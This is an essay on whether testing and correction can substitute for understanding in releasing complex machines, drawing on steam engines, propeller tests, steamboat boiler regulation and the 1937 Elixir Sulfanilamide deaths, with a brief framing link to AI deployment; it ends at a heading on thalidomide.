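# Can testing and correction replace understanding? Complex machines released before they were proven safe

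## What it means to build a machine without fully understanding it

Engineers regularly put machines into service before anyone can fully explain how they work. Builders sold steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat that applied to them. Aircraft manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes while mathematicians in England and Germany were still working out why a wing produces lift. A column in Flying magazine on the sociologist David Bloor's history of this research describes the two groups as largely cut off from each other. Without a full explanation, the builders tested their machines, put them into use and corrected what failed. Some machines became very safe this way, but others went on killing people for decades or contained a fault that nobody had designed a test to find.

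Engineers have long asked when testing and correction are enough, and AI has raised the question again. AI companies release models whose inner workings they cannot explain. Some defend releasing them in steps, which they call iterative deployment, on the grounds that they learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

Understanding a machine, in the sense that matters for safety, means having a model of how it works that predicts its behaviour in untested conditions. An engineer with such a model can work out what will happen at twice the tested pressure, while an engineer without one has to guess. Guessing can miss latent hazards, which are dangers present in a product at release that have not yet shown themselves. For example, a casting with an internal flaw that opens only in hard frost will pass every test its maker runs in summer.

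### Theory, prediction and conditions of use

A builder may lack a scientific theory of the effect a machine relies on, a model that predicts how its particular design will behave, or knowledge of the conditions in which people will use the machine. A builder can have one of these and lack another.

In the 1940s, wind tunnel tests at the US government's Ames Aeronautical Laboratory contradicted a prediction based on the new theory of supersonic flow. Walter Vincenti, a research engineer there who later became a Stanford professor and wrote about the history of engineering, describes the case in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001). Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had used the theory to calculate the drag of triangular wings. His calculation implied that a wing with its thickest line well forward would have unusually low drag.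 Vincenti's group tested two small wings in a supersonic wind tunnel, one with that line 20 per cent of the way back and one with it halfway. The first wing had more drag, so a designer who trusted the theory would have chosen the worse wing. The theory treated air as frictionless, but the forward ridge disturbed the thin layer of air next to the surface, which raised friction by more than the shape saved. The group confirmed this by coating the wings with glycerin and seeing where it dried fastest.

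Good data about a well-understood device can mislead people who don't know the conditions in which it will be used. Downer (2017) mentions in passing in *The Aviation Paradox* that when American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, the humidity and changes in soldiers' discipline undermined much of the reliability data on their rifles. The army could not have predicted how soldiers would treat their rifles just by learning more about the mechanism.

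The missing theory is probably the easiest of these gaps to live with, though it gets most of the attention. Builders can often work around it by testing, but they cannot deliberately test for a condition they have not thought of.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, published the founding work on how heat produces motion in 1824. Engineers largely ignored Carnot's work. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, a history of the period, describes how engineers pictured steam pushing in an engine much as water pushes on the vanes of a mill wheel. With that picture and a great deal of adjustment, they made engines that worked, and then ones that burned less coal. They also had good instruments. In 1796 John Southern, an employee of James Watt's firm,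 fixed a pencil to a pressure gauge and ran paper beneath it in time with the piston. The pencil drew a closed loop, which the firm could use to calculate the engine's power without any theory of heat.

Working without the theory led builders into mistakes. Watt had written in 1769 that the cylinder should stay as hot as the steam entering it, yet for the next half-century builders insulated their cylinders or left them bare more or less at whim, because they thought of the engine as a kind of water wheel and saw no reason why the cylinder's heat should matter much. The Cornish engineer Arthur Woolf tried to use steam twice, first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger one. He believed that steam at twenty pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. This estimate was far too high, and it led him to make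 the first cylinder much too small. When the engine disappointed, he searched the pistons for a nonexistent leak. Years of trial and error finally produced an engine more efficient than Watt's, but it was expensive and complicated, and other builders soon overtook it with small improvements to the ordinary design.

The two-cylinder engine proved its worth only in the 1850s. John Elder, a Glasgow builder of marine engines, knew Macquorn Rankine, the professor who turned the new science of thermodynamics into something engineers could use. Elder's engine for the steamship *Valparaiso* burned 25 per cent less coal than a comparable single-cylinder one. Engineers had made great progress without theory, but they had missed something valuable that theory then helped them recover. Woolf's trouble is a different warning, because a wrong theory led him to misread a sound test.

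The owner of a steam engine could measure its coal consumption every day, and a design that burned too much only cost money. Owners had no such daily measure of a boiler's strength, so builders learned about it from explosions.

### The Stanford propeller tests

Aviation offers a clearer example of success. In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing aircraft propellers in a small wind tunnel on campus, under a $4,000 contract from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government body that later became NASA. Vincenti used the work as a case study in a 1979 article and again in the book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He defined the method, parameter variation, as repeatedly measuring a device's performance while systematically changing its features or its working conditions. Engineers had done this since the Greeks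 built catapults. Hansen writes in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* that the method appealed to engineers because it let them solve a complex problem without completely understanding it.

The first round, which Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, set out in full, used 48 wooden models, each three feet across. Durand picked five features of a propeller:

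- pitch ratio (roughly, how far the propeller would screw forward in one turn, divided by its diameter), at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9
- pitch uniform along the blade, or varying
- a narrower or a wider blade
- a nearly straight outline, or a curved and tapering one
- a flat driving face, or a hollowed one

Three choices for the pitch ratio and two for each of the other four features make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and the workshop carved all of them. An engineer could therefore compare any model with one that differed in a single feature and see what that feature did.

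For each model the experimenters measured the wind speed V, the revolutions per second N, the thrust T, the torque Q (the twisting force needed to turn it) and the density of the air, ρ. They then boiled the readings down so that results for a three-foot model would serve for a propeller of any diameter D. The working condition became a single ratio, V/ND, and the forces became coefficients:

thrust coefficient = T / (ρD²V²)

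torque coefficient = Q / (ρD³V²)

efficiency = (thrust coefficient / torque coefficient) × (V/ND) / 2π

Durand plotted these against V/ND for every model, and a designer could work from the charts. The report gives the example of an eight-foot propeller of the same shape as model 1, turning at 1,200 revolutions a minute on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles per hour at 3,000 feet. The speed is 105.6 feet per second, so V/ND is 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. At that value, the chart for model 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685 and a torque coefficient of 0.00097. With air at 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, the thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6², or 347 pounds. The propeller absorbs about 90 horsepower and turns 74 per cent of it into useful work.

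The designer doesn't need to know what the air does as it passes over the blade, but the method still relies on some theory. Results from a three-foot propeller apply to an eight-foot one only if thrust grows with the density of the air, the area swept and the square of the speed, and Durand checked that it did. Four propellers of one shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, gave nearly the same coefficients. Narrowing the air stream from five and a half feet to four raised thrust and torque by 6 to 7 per cent, but narrowing it to five made no noticeable difference, so the tunnel was wide enough. A separate NACA report, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, used the model results to look for the mechanism of the propeller's action and to check the physical explanation that engineers generally gave for it.

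In the summer of 1924 Lesley tested five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, at speeds from 50 to 135 miles per hour, while Durand tested models of them at Stanford. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, reported that the full-sized propellers were about as efficient as the models, but that thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight. A designer can allow for an error of that size once someone has measured it. The pair eventually tested 125 propellers, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years, according to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*.

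Propeller design suited the method unusually well. When a propeller performed poorly in the wind tunnel, engineers lost only some pine and an afternoon. Performance changes gradually with shape, so a blade midway between two tested blades will behave roughly as expected. The tunnel could also reproduce the few numbers that described most of what mattered about flight.

Even in aerodynamics, the method sometimes stopped producing progress. Fred Weick, who had learned it from Durand and Lesley's work, applied it at Langley to cowlings, the metal covers around air-cooled engines. His team tried ten shapes, from a bare engine to a fully enclosed one. The enclosed engine overheated at first, but it cooled well enough with better air inlets and internal baffles, and its cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one. It raised an army biplane's top speed from 118 to 137 miles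 per hour. But further experiments from 1931 reached an impasse, and Hansen credits a more analytical programme, begun in 1934, with resolving it by studying why cowlings cooled engines at all.

### What a clean test record proves

Durand and Lesley were measuring performance, and every run gave them a number. Safety testers often see no failures at all and have to decide how much that shows about whether the machine is safe.

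Suppose that a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to ask how large p could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke, which means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true risk were any higher, at least 95 out of 100 such test programmes would have produced a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation, and described it as good for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10 per cent, compared with an exact answer of 9.5 per cent.

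If an aircraft makes 3,000 flights without a failure, we can conclude only that its risk of failure is below about 1 in 1,000 per flight. At that rate, an airline making 1,000 flights a day could have a failure every day. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million flights without a failure.

The rule is generous because it assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions are representative, and that the machine stays the same. Three thousand flights by one new aircraft in one mild summer share their weather and their freedom from wear, so they count for much less than three thousand independent trials. Representative conditions must match real use in every respect that affects the result, and testers can seldom be sure which respects those are. The third assumption is hard to reconcile with testing and correcting, since each correction produces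 a slightly different machine. Strictly, the count then goes back to zero. To carry the old record over, an engineer needs some reason to think that the change affected nothing else, and that reason has to come from understanding the machine.

Understanding can also add to a clean record through Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts from a prior, a statement of what was believable before the test, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that the prior matters especially when there are no failures to count, and that the priors statisticians use to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. For example, after 3,000 clean flights, one common choice (a uniform prior) puts the expected risk at about 1 in 3,000, and another (the Jeffreys prior) puts it at about 1 in 6,000. If the engineers instead have knowledge equivalent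 to 27,000 earlier clean flights, say from a nearly identical model, the same 3,000 flights bring the upper bound on the risk to about 1 in 10,000. The paper advises analysts to state such knowledge openly, and warns that using a pessimistic bound out of caution may lead to worse decisions later. All of this depends on the knowledge being correct, and Woolf was confident in a belief that was wrong.

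### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

If tests prove so little, one response is to forbid the machine until its maker has proved more. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent years arguing against this. His letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979), is dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it he attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes, a demand the steam engine would not have met. He argued that knowledge grows through failed predictions, and that people who may not act until they know the outcome can never do anything new.

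According to the letter, first models are seldom reliable, and later ones improve because people run the early ones and find their faults. Fewer trials mean fewer faults found. The letter also argues that proving no harm will occur is enormously expensive, because the list of conceivable harms is endless, and that money spent on imaginary dangers is unavailable when a real one arrives. Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which tries to prevent harm in advance, and resilience, the capacity to recover from the unexpected. The letter recommends a balance that leans towards resilience, by guarding against the most likely and most dangerous harms, keeping several energy technologies going, and dealing with other problems as they arise.

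How far to rely on testing and correction depends on how bad a single error can be. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) conceded in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest mistake could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually better. A review published by the Cato Institute was sympathetic to parts of the case but remarked that risk specialists already distinguished anticipation from resilience under other names.

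The steam engine is a more troubling example than the letter suggests. It did get safer through use, but many of the lessons came from accidents that harmed passengers and boiler hands, who had little say in the matter. The argument also assumes that people will notice an error and identify its cause. If a hazard injures people slowly, or in a way that looks like bad luck, nobody may learn from it for years.

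### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Trial and error also requires that people can still change course once they have seen the error. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that they usually can. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, it is easy to change but nobody knows what needs changing, and that by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

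*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why. As a technology spreads, people and institutions arrange their lives around it, and groups with an interest in its continued use form and obstruct efforts to control it. When ten copies of a machine exist, a fault is a problem for its designer, but when there are a million, it is a problem for everyone who relies on the machine.

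Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse and being wary of large, slow, capital-intensive projects in which a mistake stays hidden until the money is spent. This advice did not require new technologies to wait. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* discusses this incrementalism in a critical review of Collingridge's work, alongside present-day concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation. Collingridge's incrementalism is closer to Wildavsky's position than one might expect, since both wanted people to learn from error. Wildavsky worried that regulators would stop the trials, while Collingridge worried that the trials would continue until nobody could act on the results.

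### Approval, recall and liability

Rules have tended to follow accidents. In 2017 an engineer on a mailing list about system safety asked what people had done when a technology advanced faster than the theory explaining it, and mentioned exploding boilers. Ladkin (2017), in *Validating AI driven systems*, replied that technologies such as railways and aircraft had gone through stages. At first the parties settled each incident locally, and if the victim was socially unimportant, they usually expressed regret and changed nothing. Incidents then accumulated until they became a political matter and began to hurt sales, and lasting arrangements took shape after that.

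Those arrangements mostly combine three tools. One is premarket approval, which forbids a maker to sell a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. This puts the burden of proof on the maker and applies when, according to Collingridge, a technology is easiest to change but least understood. Approval is only as good as the tests behind it, and Downer argues that tests cannot demonstrate the reliability regulators require of reactors and airliners.

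Recall is the correction or withdrawal of a product after sale. It relies on evidence from use, which usually reveals far more than any test programme could, and the authority often has to show that the product is dangerous. Recall works only if users report failures, someone works out the cause, and the maker can still reach the product, which is possible with a car but not with a drug that a patient has already swallowed.

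Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Courts impose it after the harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for hazards beforehand, including ones that no regulator has thought of. The incentive weakens when victims cannot trace an injury to its source, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

Approval alone is rarely enough, because a trial can miss rare harms. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through a trial of 3,000 patients without a single case. If a million people then take it, it will seriously harm about a hundred of them.

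## Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1860: explosions before anyone knew the cause

In June 1816, during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, the end of a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* blew off, and scalding water swept over the crew, who had gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor. It was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the Mississippi, Ohio and other western rivers, and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

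Western steamboats used high-pressure steam engines, which were light enough for shallow rivers, powerful enough for strong currents and cheap enough for owners with little capital. James Watt had opposed such engines because he expected their boilers to burst. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts the working pressure at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch (psi) in the early years and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s.

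### How a boiler failed

A typical western boiler was a wrought-iron cylinder up to 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two wide tubes, called flues, ran through it and carried hot gases from the fire through the water. The steam inside pushed outwards and tended to split the cylinder along its length. The stress this puts on the iron is

stress = pressure × diameter / (2 × thickness)

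At 110 psi, the stress in the iron is 110 × 42 / 0.5, or 9,240 psi, and at 200 psi it is 16,800 psi. Sound, cold wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, so by this calculation the boiler had a margin of safety. Rivet holes, bad iron and corrosion reduced that margin, and heat could remove it, because red-hot iron loses most of its strength.

Water kept the flues cool as long as it covered them. Bernhardt writes that a steamboat boiler typically carried only an inch of water above its flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. When the boat stopped at a landing, the crew kept the fire going to have steam ready for departure. But the pump that fed the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the engine did. The water kept boiling away until it no longer covered the tops of the flues, and the heat softened the metal. When the metal gave way, the pressure dropped,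 and much of the remaining water turned to steam almost at once. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the overwhelming majority of explosions happened at or near docks.

Passengers could cause the same trouble by crowding to one side. The boat tilted, and water ran through the connecting pipes from the higher boilers into the lower ones. When the boat righted itself, the water flowed back over hot metal.

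People on the rivers knew that low water in the boiler was linked to explosions, but they couldn't explain why. Some believed that hot iron broke water down into hydrogen, which exploded, and witnesses reported seeing a blue flame. Others thought that water touching overheated metal turned to steam faster than any valve could release it. A few blamed electricity. Many western boatmen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, so a slow rise seemed harmless to them.

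These beliefs mattered because they called for different remedies. An engineer who found the water low might pump more in, but according to the flash theory that could set off an explosion. Opening the safety valve seemed the obvious alternative, but James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, thought the sudden release of pressure would make the water foam up onto the hot metal.

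### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate. Ingham's agents got little help from steamboat owners, who told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, had begun its own inquiry, and he offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist and chemist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked for about $1,500. Historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

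Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, to watch the water and steam, and an iron one three feet long. They then tested the theories of why boilers exploded. They found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. Injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and more water lowered it further. In an abandoned quarry outside the city, they fed steam in gradually until the boilers burst, which showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one.

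Part of the flash theory remained plausible. Although adding water to hot steam was safe in itself, letting water run back over red-hot metal might not be. Walter Johnson, a chemist on the project, plunged red-hot iron into water and measured how much steam came off. Nine pounds of iron produced about one pound of steam. Johnson calculated that if water suddenly covered the bare flues of a typical boiler, the pressure could reach 906 psi. By the formula above, that would put a stress of about 76,000 psi on the plates, more than even sound iron could bear.

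The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on the strength of boiler metals in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Few people on the rivers saw this work. Langlois and colleagues note that the report appeared in the Institute's journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. People were still arguing about the causes of explosions a decade later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a new report, with a printing of 10,000 copies.

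Even when information about explosions was well distributed, people did not always read it. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf, throwing one of its boilers into the ladies' cabin of another boat. Thomas Haldeman, a captain who saw the explosion, wrote that a boy had offered the *Knoxville*'s engineer a pamphlet on explosions that same day. The engineer refused it, saying he understood his business and had no use for such books.

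### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress first regulated boilers after the *Moselle*, a steamboat famous for its speed, blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. White (2019) argues in *Blood and Steam* that fear of sudden, random death led to steamboat regulation, and that Americans had not changed their general view of regulation.

The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required boiler inspections every six months. Inspectors had to state whether they thought the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act specified no test or standard. The owner paid each inspector five dollars. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory, when not fraudulent, and consider even a thorough visual inspection nearly useless without a pressure test.

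The act also required the master to open the safety valve at every stop. This kept the pressure down, but it let out steam while the feed pump was idle, which could lower the water level. An earlier bill, which failed in 1832, came closer to addressing the real danger. It would have forbidden boats to build up steam at a stop without enough water.

Congress relied heavily on liability. Under the 1838 act, a court would presume that negligence had caused an explosion unless the owner could show otherwise. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

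In August 1852 the U.S. Congress required inspectors to judge boilers on passenger boats by measurement instead of opinion. Once a year they had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The standard was a new 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates, which had a working pressure of 110 psi and was tested at 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler that fails the test leaks or tears without exploding.

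An inspector could use this hydrostatic test without knowing why boilers exploded, since a boiler that held 165 psi was strong enough for 110 psi. But the test used cold water in a full boiler, so it could not reproduce what happened when a flue was uncovered by water and became red-hot. The act dealt with that danger separately by requiring pumps that could keep the water four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving.

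The new steamboat law also required safety valves, and inspectors could put one of them out of the crew's reach. Engineers and pilots needed licences, and boiler plate had to carry a stamp showing its quality. Western owners favoured government-funded inspections, and owners persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence. But Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that a number of captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition against the law, which the magazine took to be a step towards repeal.

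Inspectors enforced the pressure limit loosely. Bernhardt found that they were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170 psi. The statute set the limit at 110 psi, though Bernhardt gives it as 150.

### Whether the law made boats safer

The historian John Burke told this story in 1966 as one of failure and reform. In Burke's account, the country had trusted owners to protect passengers out of self-interest, explosions showed that they did not, and public anger and scientific advice gradually brought effective federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, objected that Burke had counted explosions without asking how much people were travelling. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of the distance travelled by passengers and crew. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

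| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 550 | 27 | 202 | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| 1831–1838 | 2,990 | 63 | 735 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 1839–1845 | 5,870 | 61 | 450 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1846–1852 | 11,000 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 20,750 | 47 | 578 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The explosion rate fell from about 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.002 in 1860, and most of that fall came before 1852. This makes it hard to argue, as Burke does, that the system was out of control. But Langlois and colleagues go too far in saying that safety rose steadily from the start. Between 1839 and 1852 the explosion rate fell only slowly, and deaths per mile rose slightly, probably because boats were getting bigger and more crowded.

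To separate the effect of the law from the trend, they fitted an equation to the 36 yearly rates:

ln(explosion rate) = −18.857 − 0.176 × time + 1.747 × ln(fleet age) + 4.129 × ln(crowding) − 1.049 × law

"Time" counts the years, and "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, the last term multiplies the rate after 1852 by e^(−1.049), or 0.35. Explosions per mile were therefore about 65 per cent lower after the act than expected from the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. With the other factors held fixed, the rate fell by about 16 per cent a year. A similar variable for the 1838 act was never statistically significant.

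They also fitted the trend to the years before the 1852 act and projected it forward. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, and the actual rate was again 0.0022. Multiplied by the traffic, the projected rates imply about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

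The drop after 1852 is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. The data cover only eight years after the act, with three to ten explosions in each. Nobody recorded passenger mileage, so economic historians had to reconstruct it, and even famous death tolls are in doubt. Langlois and colleagues give 151 dead for the *Moselle*, while White gives 81. Their paper is also a first draft and appears to contain errors. The mileage printed for 1830 is identical to that for 1828, although tonnage had grown by more than a quarter. In a test of whether the same equation fits the years before and after the act, the printed result is 5.31, but the draft's own figures give about 3.9, which is still above the 2.71 needed to conclude that something had changed.

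The cause of the change is harder to establish. In the years just before the act, boats widely adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that could feed the boilers while the main engine stood still. Better glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends came in at about the same time. These would have kept saving lives without any law, so the equation may credit the act with some of their effect. But the projection also assumes that the rate would have kept falling quickly, when it had nearly levelled off, which would make the act look less effective than it was. Moving the "law" variable to 1848 or 1850 left it with no significant effect, which suggests that the break came at about the time of the act.

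The paper's dismissal of the 1838 act also calls for some caution, because the explosion rate halved between 1831–1838 and 1839–1845, and the paper does not print the model used to test for an effect. Still, it is difficult to see how such poor inspections could have halved the rate.

Most improvements to boilers before 1840 probably came from trial and error, which later produced the doctor pump. Boatmen did not need a correct theory to see that boilers short of water exploded and that a pump that kept running would help. But learning this way was slow, and explosions killed about 2,500 people on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852.

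Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation. Denault, one of the three, had gone further in a dissertation the year before. According to Bernhardt, it found no proof that the inspection service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries, and gave most of the credit to what industry had learned from government research about the strength of boilers. But the case for research rests largely on timing, because the equation does not measure who had read the reports. The wide distribution in 1849 did not bring a quick improvement either, as there were 16 explosions in 1850 and 16 in 1852.

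The law seems to have made owners use a known precaution, which neither experience nor research had done. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council had reached no definite conclusion about why boilers exploded, but it had recommended testing them much as gunmakers tested barrels, and locking one of two safety valves against tampering. Congress took 35 years to adopt the panel's pressure test, more because of politics than missing science.

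### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 act also required boilers to carry a device that came more directly from research, an alloy that would melt at a set temperature and let steam escape. In a boiler with enough water, steam at a given pressure has a fixed temperature, so one piece of alloy could guard against both excess pressure and an overheated flue that water no longer covered.

French factories already covered holes in their boilers with plates of such an alloy. But when a plate melted, all the steam escaped, which could leave a boat drifting without power. The Franklin Institute also found that steam pressure squeezed some ingredients out of the alloy and changed its melting point. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor and son of the engine builder Oliver Evans, put the alloy in a closed cup beneath a plunger. When the alloy melted, the plunger sank and opened a small valve that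 sounded an alarm. The cup kept the metal in place, so the crew could reset the device once the metal cooled.

The Treasury Department made the guard the centrepiece of its safety programme and had it fitted to hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Officials saw it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers. Engineers called it a "humbug" and complained that it took away control of their machinery. This was a serious objection, since a boat in a fast current sometimes needed a burst of extra steam to avoid hitting a bank or another vessel. But engineers also had a long habit of tampering with safety devices to gain speed. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with a guard, but within a few years the inspectors had quietly abandoned the device.

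Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well, though the quarrel was also about who counted as an expert. The guard was based on sound laboratory work and a reasonable principle, but the Treasury put it on hundreds of boats without good evidence from ordinary service. The doctor pump spread without any such campaign, perhaps because it made the engineer's job easier.

### Leveson's comparison with software

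Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who also studied the Therac-25 radiation machine accidents, uses this history to warn programmers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argues that boiler technology lagged behind steam engines, much as software engineering lagged behind computer hardware. Engineers added safety valves and plugs designed to melt, but according to Leveson, explosions kept increasing because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler. She concludes that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation, and that software does too.

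Yearly boiler explosions on the western rivers rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1852, but travel grew about fortyfold, so the risk per mile fell by about nine-tenths. The sharpest improvement came in 1853, before scientists understood how boilers generate steam. By Leveson's account, they did not understand this until well after the middle of the century. Boilers became much safer while they were only partly understood, helped by a strength test that did not require full understanding.

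This may make the outlook for software worse. The hydrostatic test works because a boiler that survives a high pressure will also survive a lower one. The same reasoning doesn't hold for a program, which can handle a difficult input correctly and fail on one that looks easier. Leveson's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed history. She recommends simple designs and independent hardware protection, and prefers a Canadian reactor shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code to a British one with 100,000. She is also right that boiler designers expected too much of operators, who had little training and were under pressure to override safety devices.

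The 1852 act did not cover locomotives or boilers on land, and these went on exploding. An insurance company counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had about half the population and had enforced high standards for decades. The United States eventually adopted uniform boiler codes through the efforts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

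In older boilers, the edges of the plates overlap at the seam, and cracks can grow there very slowly as the metal heats and cools. A single pressure test can easily miss them. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, explains that because of these cracks, the ASME code bars boilers with such seams from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old. It warns owners not to assume that a boiler is safe because it has run since 1902, as every firing may have lengthened a crack they cannot see.

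## Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide: how proof of safety before sale became law

After 1852, federal inspectors pressure-tested the boilers of American passenger steamboats every year, but in 1937 an American drug company could still sell a new medicine without testing it, even on animals. Congress had been arguing for years over how to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which most people agreed was obsolete.

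### The Elixir, 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections, and doctors had prescribed it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how Harold Watkins, the firm's chief chemist, then found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in early September the firm began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

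Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Patients, many of them children with sore throats, stopped passing urine and were ill for one to three weeks. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory soon identified the solvent as the poison. In total, 105 people died and more than 300 were hospitalized, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

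Preventing the poisonings did not require a theory of how the solvent damaged the kidneys. Medical journals had already published evidence that it was toxic, and a few cheap animal experiments would have confirmed it. Sulfanilamide had a good record, and Watkins assumed that the new recipe would be safe too.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work recovering the bottles. The company had first sent telegrams asking for the product back without mentioning that it was lethal, so the agency made it send stronger ones. Some druggists had sold the elixir to strangers, and some doctors hid what had happened. One doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, when four had. The inspector found one of the bottles on a grave, where the family had left it according to custom.

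The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill made. Those six gallons killed roughly 18 people each. At that rate, the rest would have killed about 4,200. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, gives a similar figure of up to 4,000 lives saved.

The recall had a flimsy legal basis. Selling a poisonous medicine was legal unless it was mislabelled, and an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. The firm paid a $26,000 fine for misbranding, the only charge it faced, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. Its owner denied any responsibility, and Watkins killed himself.

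### What the 1938 act required

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA an application with the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods and reports of tests showing that it was safe for the use on the label. This moved only part of the burden of proof to the maker, because the company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

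The act also let companies send unapproved drugs to qualified experts for investigation. It did not require the companies to tell the FDA who was receiving the drugs or what happened to the patients.

### Thalidomide in West Germany, 1957 to 1961

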